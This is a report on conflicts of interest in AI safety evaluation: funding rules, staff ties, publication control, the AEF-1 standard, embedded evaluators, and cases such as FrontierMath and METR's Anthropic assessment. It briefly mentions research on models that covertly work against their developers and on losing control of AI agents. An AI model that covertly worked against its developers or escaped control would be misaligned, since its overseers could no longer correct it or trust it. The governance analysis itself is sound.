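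Thürmer and colleagues compared activist scientists with non-activist ones in two experiments with American adults. In the first, 491 people read about one scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who gave public lectures. They rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. The activist again scored lower, and people also trusted the activist's field less.

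The first experiment is especially relevant to firewalls because the activist said, "I don't see a strong divide between my research world and my activist world." If Lindenfield had a firewall, it would say nearly the opposite. Some of the lost trust may have come from this remark rather than the rallies, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. People also read both profiles one after the other, which would have made the difference more noticeable than it usually is.

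Van Sebille and colleagues describe earlier research in which a persuasive tone reduced trust in scientists when readers had expected neutral information, but not when the scientists were open about their aims. The finding fits Pielke's warning about stealth advocates and suggests that Lindenfield would lose less trust by stating its support for the bill than by letting an aide discover it later.

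Average ratings can hide partisan differences among readers. In one American survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. If a bill needs votes from both parties, a small gain in support among people who already agree won't make up for losing the others.

### When a journal endorses a candidate

Taking sides in party politics seems to be riskier for researchers than advocating policy. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Zhang recruited about 4,000 Americans and showed some a message about the endorsement and others a message about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to ask for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines when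 offered them. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

Unlike most of the climate studies, Zhang's experiment measured a choice as well as an opinion. *Nature* responded that it would still endorse candidates when it thought this was necessary. US tax law bars charities from endorsing candidates, but a sister organization with the same name can support them to some extent, and readers may not notice which of the two is speaking.

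Most of this research concerns doctors and climate scientists. Nobody appears to have given legislative aides the same AI policy report from a group like Lindenfield with different notes about its funders and its authors' lobbying, then compared their reactions. Readers may respond differently to an AI researcher who warns about a new technology than to a climate scientist, whose cause most of them already have an opinion about.

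### What a useful disclosure would tell readers

Putting disclosures on a report's first page is a sensible minimum, and they also belong in any summary circulated separately. But the note in the coin game was in large bold type right under the advice, and most of the journal reviewers remembered what they had read, so prominence is not enough, and readers also need to know what to do with the information.

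Lindenfield's note could start by stating which way each interest, including its own, might bias the findings. It could then identify the definition of a "serious" fault as the decision most open to bias, and show the counts under strict and loose definitions side by side. The aide could see how much the count depends on that definition without guessing at anyone's motives.

An independent estimate would help more. In their 2011 paper, Cain and colleagues found that people corrected better for biased advice when they saw it directly beside unbiased advice. Lindenfield could pay an outside statistician to reclassify the faults, then print both counts, even if they differed.

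Some disclosures should go to people with more time and authority than an aide. John and colleagues suggest that journal editors bring in a methods expert or an extra reviewer when authors have serious conflicts. A think tank could make this automatic, for instance by requiring its research director to send the data out for checking before publication whenever a funder stood to gain from a report's recommendations. Watchdog groups can also use disclosures to look for patterns across many reports, but they need exact amounts in a searchable format, which would clutter a report's first page.

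Disclosure may help even if every reader ignores it. John and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers were more likely to avoid conflicts of interest if they knew they would have to disclose them. Cain adds in a dissertation that people may rearrange their affairs to stay just outside the rule, as Lindenfield's author could do by ending her consulting work a month before the look-back period began. Cain and Banker worry that organizations will settle for disclosing conflicts they could have removed. Lindenfield, for example, could disclose Tarnbrook's $250,000 thoroughly when it could have found another funder for the study.

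## Which safeguards AI safety groups have adopted

Lindenfield could turn down Tarnbrook's $250,000 or take it and tell readers. AI safety groups that test the leading companies' models face a similar choice and have handled it in different ways.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It takes no money from those companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Transluce, which builds tools for overseeing AI systems and tests models, accepts donations from such employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, reports the share of its revenue that came from those donations.

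Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, also charges AI companies, but its *We are committed to transparency* caps the total. Epoch AI publishes data on AI trends and builds difficult tests of models' abilities. Its *Funders* lists its large donors and its clients, which include several AI companies.

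The table adds SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy institute. GovAI's page is undated and describes a period when the charity Effective Ventures was its legal sponsor, so its rules may have changed. "None found" means that no rule turned up on a group's pages about its funding and independence, though the group may still have one.

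| Group | Separate lobbying body | Named funders | Limits on AI company money | Staff conflict rules | Publication control | Rule about lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None found | Many names, no sums | Refuses money from companies and their employees, but uses free tokens | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | No general rule found, but publishes its own assessments | None found |
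| Apollo Research | None found | None found | No fees that depend on results, and no other grants or investments from those it tests | Recusal for financial interests | Refuses work that would misrepresent its results | None found |
| Transluce | None found | Shares of revenue, no names | Accepts it with disclosure | Reporting and recusal, including for spouses' interests | No funder gets editorial control | None found |
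| FAR.AI | None found | Financial statements, but no donor list found | At most 10% of revenue | None found | Keeps the right to publish what isn't confidential | None found |
| Epoch AI | None found | Donors of $70,000 or more, mostly with sums | Accepts paid work and names most clients | An earlier funding page had a section on conflicts | Looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners | Doesn't lobby or recommend policies |
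| SecureBio | None found | Funding for each assessment | Accepts costs from some companies, never tied to results | Has a conflict policy and discloses conflicts in reports | Controls its own analysis and reports | None found |
| GovAI | None found | Main funders, no sums | No donations from for-profit organizations | Recusal, with stricter terms for strong conflicts | None found | None found |

### Money from AI companies and their employees

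Suppose a group with annual revenue of $3 million plans to test a company's new model. The company offers a $400,000 fee, and one of its engineers separately offers to donate $400,000.

METR would refuse both the company's evaluation fee and the engineer's gift. Apollo could take the fee if it was a fair price and didn't depend on the result, and its published rules don't mention gifts from a client's employees. Transluce could take both, but it would have to disclose that the company paid for the evaluation and add the engineer's gift to the share of revenue it publishes. FAR.AI would have to limit the fee to $300,000. Its cap covers companies and charities acting on their behalf, so the engineer's gift probably wouldn't count. Epoch could also take both. It would list the gift, because it exceeds $70,000, and name the company as a client, but it doesn't publish what clients pay.

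METR's rule is the strictest on cash, but AI companies give it many free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using their models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that has never donated money to METR could still withdraw the free tokens.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the computing power, funding and model access that evaluations rely on. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the grant lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can take them back. Paying for the tokens would solve only part of METR's problem, since METR would still need the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

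METR can afford to turn down company money. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A newer group without such donors might have to accept a company's fee or not do the test.

Transluce received 38% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of AI company employees, with 32% from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. That is a larger share than the third of Lindenfield's budget that comes from Tarnbrook. The employees' money was all unrestricted, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

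It is hard to say which way these donations might bias an evaluation. An Anthropic employee with shares in the company would probably lose money if a report badly damaged it. But someone who gives to an AI safety group may well want the group to be tough on everyone, including Anthropic. The donations could also make Transluce's staff more reluctant to annoy the people who supply a third of its revenue, whatever those people want.

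Transluce's category of "developer employees" covers only people who worked for an AI company when they donated, so its percentages would leave out a founder who had left a month earlier with a fortune in shares. Transluce does treat the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, so OpenAI could not avoid the rule by giving through its foundation.

Apollo defends charging fees by pointing to the larger, well-established industries that it thinks AI evaluation should be modeled on. If evaluators worked for free, AI companies would get a valuable service at donors' expense. Apollo bans fees tied to results, so a client can't pay for a particular answer, and it bans other grants and investments, so a client can't add a reward on the side. Neither ban stops an evaluator from hoping that the client will hire it again. In the Gujarat experiment, the reform that made auditors more honest included taking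 away the plants' power to choose and pay them. Apollo says that fees are its arrangement for now and that other mechanisms may be promising later.

FAR.AI's cap addresses the hope of repeat business more directly. If every AI company stopped hiring FAR.AI, it would lose at most a tenth of its revenue, which would hurt but probably not close it. FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers.

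Epoch has another kind of financial interest, because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It reasons that the gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This may be sensible financial planning, but those stocks would probably rise if investors came to expect faster AI progress, a subject Epoch studies. Transluce, as an organization, holds no equity in AI developers.

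### Staff with ties to the companies they study

People who know enough to test the most advanced models have often worked at the companies that make them, or have friends or spouses who work there. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave evaluators short of expertise, just as it would the National Academies.

METR's conflict policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), uses a broad test. METR writes down the full details of a staff member's possible conflict and how that person contributed, then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would trust the assessment materially less.

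Asking what a reasonable outsider would want to know could catch interests that a form about shares and salaries would miss. For example, an outsider might well want to know if a METR researcher had spent a year campaigning for a testing bill. The drawback is that METR has to guess how an outsider would react, and its staff will tend to think well of colleagues they know.

Transluce's rule is easier to apply. At a minimum, people who work for an AI developer or have a significant financial interest in it cannot evaluate that developer's systems. The rule covers board members and some contractors as well as employees, and it counts interests held by a spouse or dependent. The policy doesn't define "significant," so it's unclear whether the rule would have applied if the husband of Lindenfield's lead author had owned $40,000 of shares in an AI developer.

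GovAI distinguishes moderate from strong conflicts of interest. A person with either should stay out of the decision, but a person with a strong conflict should also avoid offering opinions that could bias it. The extra restriction matters because a respected colleague can influence a decision without voting on it. GovAI clearly needed such a rule because its founder, Allan Dafoe, chaired its advisory board while leading long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

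### Who decides what gets published

An evaluator that tests an unreleased model learns things the company has good reason to keep secret. It is difficult to protect those secrets without giving the company a way to hide bad results.

FAR.AI will delay a report to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it, but not to protect a particular company from competitive harm. It says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. However, it sometimes signs non-disclosure agreements and often can't comment on its tests of models before release, so readers can't tell from its silence whether it found a serious problem, found none or never tested the model. It refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on models that are already public.

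SecureBio lets developers read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but doesn't let them remove unfavorable results. If SecureBio takes something out, it says whether the omission affects the conclusions. When it considers publication appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company doesn't control how readers first hear about the findings.

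Apollo gives itself more discretion. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify making it more open. The aim is to avoid spreading dangerous methods, but a group can also use such discretion to keep an awkward result private, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Lindenfield's unpublished memo raises the same problem.

METR also restricts information internally. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The levels also apply to information about policy work and funding. METR designed the system to prevent leaks, but it could serve as part of a firewall too, because policy staff who don't know about an evaluation can't try to influence it.

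These rules mostly protect an evaluator's control over its own report. They do much less to ensure the kind of outside review that the National Academies require. Apollo says it invites peer review, but that is not a promise that outsiders will check every report before publication.

### AEF-1

The evaluators have also written a common standard. Transluce's *Governance* and Bak-Coleman describe the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organizations that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 the forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist.

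AEF-1 applies to a specific evaluation, so an organization could meet the standard for one evaluation but not the next. Adan and colleagues summarize its main conditions. An evaluator needs enough access to the model, at least to ask it open-ended questions and ideally to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time to explore unexpected results, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

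These conditions belong in a standard on independence because a company can weaken an evaluation without changing the report. An evaluator given three days with a model and a limited number of questions may miss serious problems and truthfully report that it found none.

Several clauses deal with conflicts of interest. Under section 2.2, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, the company that provides the system must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including whether anyone working on it is also employed by the company or a direct competitor, and whether a competitor owns part of the evaluator.

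If Lindenfield tested a model itself, it would pass section 2.2 as long as the model's developer had no control over Lindenfield's budget or management. It could also answer "no" to the question about jobs, since its lead author works only for Lindenfield. Lindenfield would have to decide whether its campaign for mandatory testing counts as a conflict under the general duty to disclose. Many readers would consider the campaign a conflict, but the question about jobs would not prompt anyone to think of it. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has much larger gaps, including for people who recently left an AI company.

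AEF-1 covers the groups that wrote it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits AEF-1 to authors including Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. Evaluators know better than most how a company can obstruct a test, so it makes sense for them to write rules against it. But they have less reason to write strict rules about their own donors and former employers.

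SecureBio publishes a heading-by-heading account of how it follows the AEF-1 standard, and Transluce designed its independence policy to satisfy section 2.3 of the standard.

### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. These evaluators could watch how the company trains and uses a model instead of testing only the finished version. They would also be easier to influence, because they would depend on the company for their desks, computer access and daily conversations.

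On September 18 the forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed at first. It asks companies to accept five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, control their own reports, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
2. Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
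3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject to limited redactions.
4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would continue if the findings were unwelcome.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to some sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

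The letter's ownership rule is stricter than section 2.2 of AEF-1, which forbids control by the company under evaluation. The letter says that no frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models) should own or govern an embedded evaluator. It also rules out "other significant commercial business" with these companies. That could become a problem for Apollo, which promotes its own tool, Watcher, on its website. Apollo's published norms forbid miscellaneous grants and investments from companies it tests, but don't mention selling them a product.

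The funding condition is the most ambitious and the least specific. A company could still end an evaluator's access after a harsh report, but a guaranteed budget would let the evaluator pay its staff while it looked for other work. The letter doesn't specify who should provide the money. Donors already do so for METR, and a common pool could do the same for evaluators that charge fees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to reconcile with embedding, because an embedded evaluator depends on the company for nearly everything it needs to do the job. In November,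 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### Foundations with policy aims

Most of these rules focus on money from AI companies, which is understandable for groups whose job is to judge those companies. But foundations supply much of the money in AI safety, and some of them also want governments to regulate AI.

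Epoch's donor page is detailed enough to show how much of its donated money comes from one foundation. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds both research and policy work, and reducing the risks of advanced AI is one of its main causes. It has granted Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the approximately $50.1 million in donations with listed amounts. These figures exclude small gifts, client fees and one grant with no published amount.

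Nothing on the page suggests that Coefficient Giving has influenced Epoch's findings. But if an AI company had supplied 96% of an evaluator's donations, few people would call the evaluator independent without closer scrutiny. Most of the other groups don't publish enough for readers to calculate their largest donor's share. METR names many supporters, including foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, but readers can't tell whether one of them gave half the money. GovAI said that most of its funding up to then had come from Open Philanthropy.

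A few rules do cover foundations. Transluce won't accept money from any funder that wants editorial control or wants to forbid an area of research. GovAI refuses any donation that it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy. Epoch says it wants to be able to state what it believes is true, whoever paid for the work. All three would stop a foundation from ordering a change to a report. They wouldn't affect a foundation's power to choose which groups grow, which is the main concern of critics of dependence on funders.

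A group could also tell readers what its largest funders are campaigning for. Transluce's evaluation reports disclose funding from the company under test, its immediate competitors or their employees. Transluce could add a sentence about any donor that also pays for lobbying on AI testing.

### The research groups' own policy work

Of the seven groups in the table, only Epoch publishes a clear rule about lobbying. Epoch doesn't lobby, take a position on AI policy or make policy recommendations. It will point out a policy's consequences, for example by estimating how many developers a rule with a computing-power threshold would cover, or showing that the threshold would have to rise to keep that number small. This is close to the role Pielke calls the honest broker, though Epoch doesn't set out a full range of choices.

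Like the Pew Research Center, Epoch has no bill to protect, but it gives up the chance to propose better rules. Its staff also disagree about whether faster AI progress would be good for the world, which probably makes it easier for someone to challenge a slanted summary.

Other evaluators work closer to government. METR has commented to several US agencies, including in 2024 on a proposed rule about what AI developers would have to report. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also testified to the Senate. Much of this is advocacy that the tax rules don't count as lobbying.

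An evaluator may have a stake in the policies it recommends even when it isn't lobbying. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls public third-party assessments of AI development "urgently needed." Apollo may well be right, but it earns fees from evaluations and was among the assessors OpenAI chose in November. If a law required such assessments, Apollo would probably gain business, just as Tarnbrook would from the bill that Lindenfield supports. To some extent, the same is true of every evaluator whose leaders signed the forum's letter.

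Apollo's communication norms come closest to addressing this. Under them, the company's policy proposals should be justifiable and derive from its research. That helps if the research comes first, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing research to support a proposal it already favors. METR's reasonable-person test could also cover such interests if METR applied it to the organization as well as to individuals.

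Policy institutes need a rule more, because recommending policies is part of their job. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank in Washington, study what governments should do about AI. Such a rule could let researchers explain a recommendation to officials but leave asking for votes to other staff. GovAI's page covers donors and personal conflicts in some detail, but not how far its researchers may go in promoting a recommendation.

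### The groups that campaign

Legal structure matters more for groups that openly campaign. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) separates its research charity, led by Dan Hendrycks, from the CAIS Action Fund, a 501(c)(4). In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and undergo outside audits. In California, outside groups that help draft and promote a bill can be its co-sponsors. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

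CAIS also builds tests of AI models, so its research can bear directly on the kind of law its sister organization, the Action Fund, wants. Separate incorporation alone doesn't protect those tests. CAIS would also need to keep the Action Fund's staff from choosing what the tests measure or when CAIS publishes the results.

Encode, which began as a youth organization, was another co-sponsor of SB 1047. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led at its launch by former congressman Brad Carson, was set up as a 501(c)(4), so lobbying can be its main activity. A reader who knows this can treat an ARI paper as an argument from one side, which is what Pielke asked of open advocates. The evidence in the paper may still be sound, but the reader has a reason to check what it leaves out.

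The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a charity that does both research and lobbying. It organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it pressed the European Union to include general-purpose models in its AI Act. It also publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices.

FLI resembles the version of Lindenfield that has an endowment. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it has less need than most groups to please a donor who might not renew a grant. Its campaigns still give it a reason to hope the companies get low grades, because low grades strengthen the case for regulating them.

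The Future of Life Institute (FLI) partly separates grading from campaigning in its AI Safety Index. FLI's staff collect the evidence, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. A campaigner at FLI can't directly lower a company's grade, but FLI still decides which practices the index covers and what evidence the panel sees. It could separate the roles further by asking people with no part in its campaigns to choose the practices.

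Lobbying reports can help readers see how much a group campaigns, but the figures are scattered. Organizations whose own staff lobby the federal government above a minimum level file quarterly reports with Congress. Charities also report their lobbying in a section of their annual tax return that 501(c)(4)s don't have to complete. State lobbying is recorded by each state, so work on SB 1047 would not appear in the federal reports. Comparisons are also less exact because charities that have chosen the spending test can use the tax definition of lobbying in their federal reports, while other groups must use a different one.

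These records can show what a group spent and often which bills it worked on, but not whether its lobbyists read a research report before publication or asked for changes to it.

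## How the AI safety groups' safeguards have held up

Since 2025, public tests of these rules have mostly involved AI companies' money, access and job offers rather than lobbyists.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished math problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. The paper introducing the benchmark didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for it.

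On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch revised its paper around the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. That support became widely known only in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors hadn't known about it. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six mathematicians who had made major contributions told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have special access to the problems. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had.

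A medical journal would have expected Epoch to name OpenAI in the first version of the paper, but a contract barred Epoch from doing so until around the time o3 was announced. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted this was a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

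OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Even a company that kept its promise not to train on them could use them to choose between several versions of a model, which would inflate the chosen version's score.

Epoch then published the details of OpenAI's access and set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the other 250, readers would have reason to be suspicious. When Epoch later added a harder tier of problems, it disclosed OpenAI's funding and access.

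Epoch also ran its own test, and in April 2025 it published a score far below the one its funder, OpenAI, had advertised. The version of o3 on sale to the public solved only about 10% of the problems, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. This doesn't show that the 25% was false, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems in the meantime.

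Epoch now names most of its clients, which would probably have revealed OpenAI's role had it done so earlier. The policy works only if Epoch turns down contracts that forbid disclosure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR doesn't take money from AI companies, so the main test of its safeguards came from its access to a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data.

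METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, but including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

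Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze data. This arrangement fits METR's published policy. The tokens probably mattered less here than Anthropic's control over what METR could see and publish.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It used that right to publish a table of the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

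METR's conflicts of interest matter more than they would in an ordinary paper because nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate METR's estimate from the full evidence. By contrast, someone who distrusts Lindenfield can count the faults in its 40 models again.

One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It seems to have followed its own conflict policy.

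Other institutions have stricter rules. US federal employees, for example, generally have to stay out of matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. METR could have required the same, although such a small team would have lost a good deal of expertise by taking one person off the work. Review by a colleague is a reasonable compromise, but the colleague may not notice a question that the first evaluator never asked.

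Anthropic also withdrew one part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The episode shows that an evaluator's freedom to decide what to test, one of AEF-1's conditions, is worth little if the company can withhold the data. METR did at least disclose that the question went unanswered.

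The assessment revealed some things that Anthropic had kept private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

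The statement "37 of 40 models had no new serious fault" accurately describes Lindenfield's results, much as "less than two" accurately describes 1.97. Readers could see what the wording left out only because an outsider had read both versions.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in print. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

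### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators on October 15, while METR's team was still at work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given six METR employees company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, added that they could publish their conclusions and Anthropic could not veto them.

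The lack of a veto is an improvement. Five days later, METR published another review, written under older terms, of a different part of the August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review entirely or redacted any part of it, though Anthropic did neither.

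Under the new approach, Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. It said that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would restrict redactions to a time-limited process that protects critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" from the November assessment was broader. But Anthropic could argue that anything useful to a rival developer is intellectual property, so the letter's wording might not have protected much of the evidence from redaction. A stronger rule would let someone other than the company decide whether each redaction was justified.

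Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, raises the more familiar problem of a company paying its own evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

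Accenture does other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organizations use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The forum's letter rules out other significant business of this kind for embedded evaluators. The letter came out on the same day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Each investment would be about 14 times METR's $71 million in recent commitments. If evaluators that depend on the companies grow much faster than those that don't, strict rules at METR will protect a shrinking share of the field.

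### The gaps in AEF-1

On November 28, 2026, the computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman published a critical post about the forum that mapped its members' ties to AI companies and their investors. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, so he made that standard the subject of a second critical post on December 3.

Bak-Coleman complained that AEF-1's 39 references are nearly all about AI and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. As an example, he described a hypothetical evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers the evaluator a well-paid job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

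An honest evaluator would have to mention most of these ties under section 2.4's general duty to disclose conflicts, even where the checklist has no specific item for them. But checklists exist partly because people don't recognize their own conflicts, so each gap is worth examining.

**Recent employment.** AEF-1's question about jobs covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman is right that this leaves out people who have just quit, finished a consulting contract or received a job offer. METR could truthfully answer "No" for the Anthropic assessment despite its team member's discussions about a job, which METR disclosed separately.

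He gives two other examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the company's published safety account of its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model.

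Neither example shows that the work was biased, and a former employee may be harder on a company than a stranger would be. Still, AEF-1's question about current jobs would not cover consulting like that of Lindenfield's lead author, which ended 26 months before publication. The 48-month period that *PNAS* uses would easily fix this, because an evaluator would have to declare such work.

Section 2.2 bans control of an evaluator by the company it evaluates, but not by that company's rivals. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic without violating the section. The evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI owned in it, but that is a much weaker requirement than a ban.

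Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, that stake would have to be disclosed in an evaluation under AEF-1.

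For comparison, when two American heart associations write medical guidelines, they treat a panelist's tie to a competitor as relevant. The panelist may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations the tie affects. The stricter ownership rule in the forum's later letter partly closes the gap.

AEF-1 covers direct equity held by a spouse, partner or dependent. The sister in Bak-Coleman's example is none of these, so the evaluator could give her his shares without having to declare them under that provision. The National Academies' rule on shares covers much the same people, so AEF-1 isn't unusually lax here.

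Friendships are harder to handle because many people in the field have shared offices or homes, so a rule that covered every friend would exclude almost everyone. A narrower rule could cover close relationships with people whose work or pay the evaluation might affect.

**Future access.** AEF-1 governs one evaluation at a time, so it can do little about the pressure an evaluator feels when it hopes to be invited back. In the November assessment, METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its access to companies. A company could reduce this pressure by promising an evaluator access for a fixed period, such as two years, whatever the evaluator found.

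**Donors' stakes.** Bak-Coleman's last objection is that an evaluator's donors can own part of an AI company without the evaluator having to reveal it. AEF-1's ownership provisions cover shares in the evaluator and shares its staff own. A charity has no shareholders, so a donor with a large stake in the company under evaluation can easily fall outside these provisions. The general duty might cover such a donor, but a group that didn't know about the investment couldn't disclose it.

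### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

AEF-1's critics mostly want better rules, but Gyges, who writes the newsletter *Very Sane AI*, thinks no disclosure could make METR a suitable check on Anthropic.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, gave METR as an example and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank. METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic can end its access.

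Gyges's most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research center that also hosted some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges suspects that many METR staff would have one by the same standard, and suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the results.

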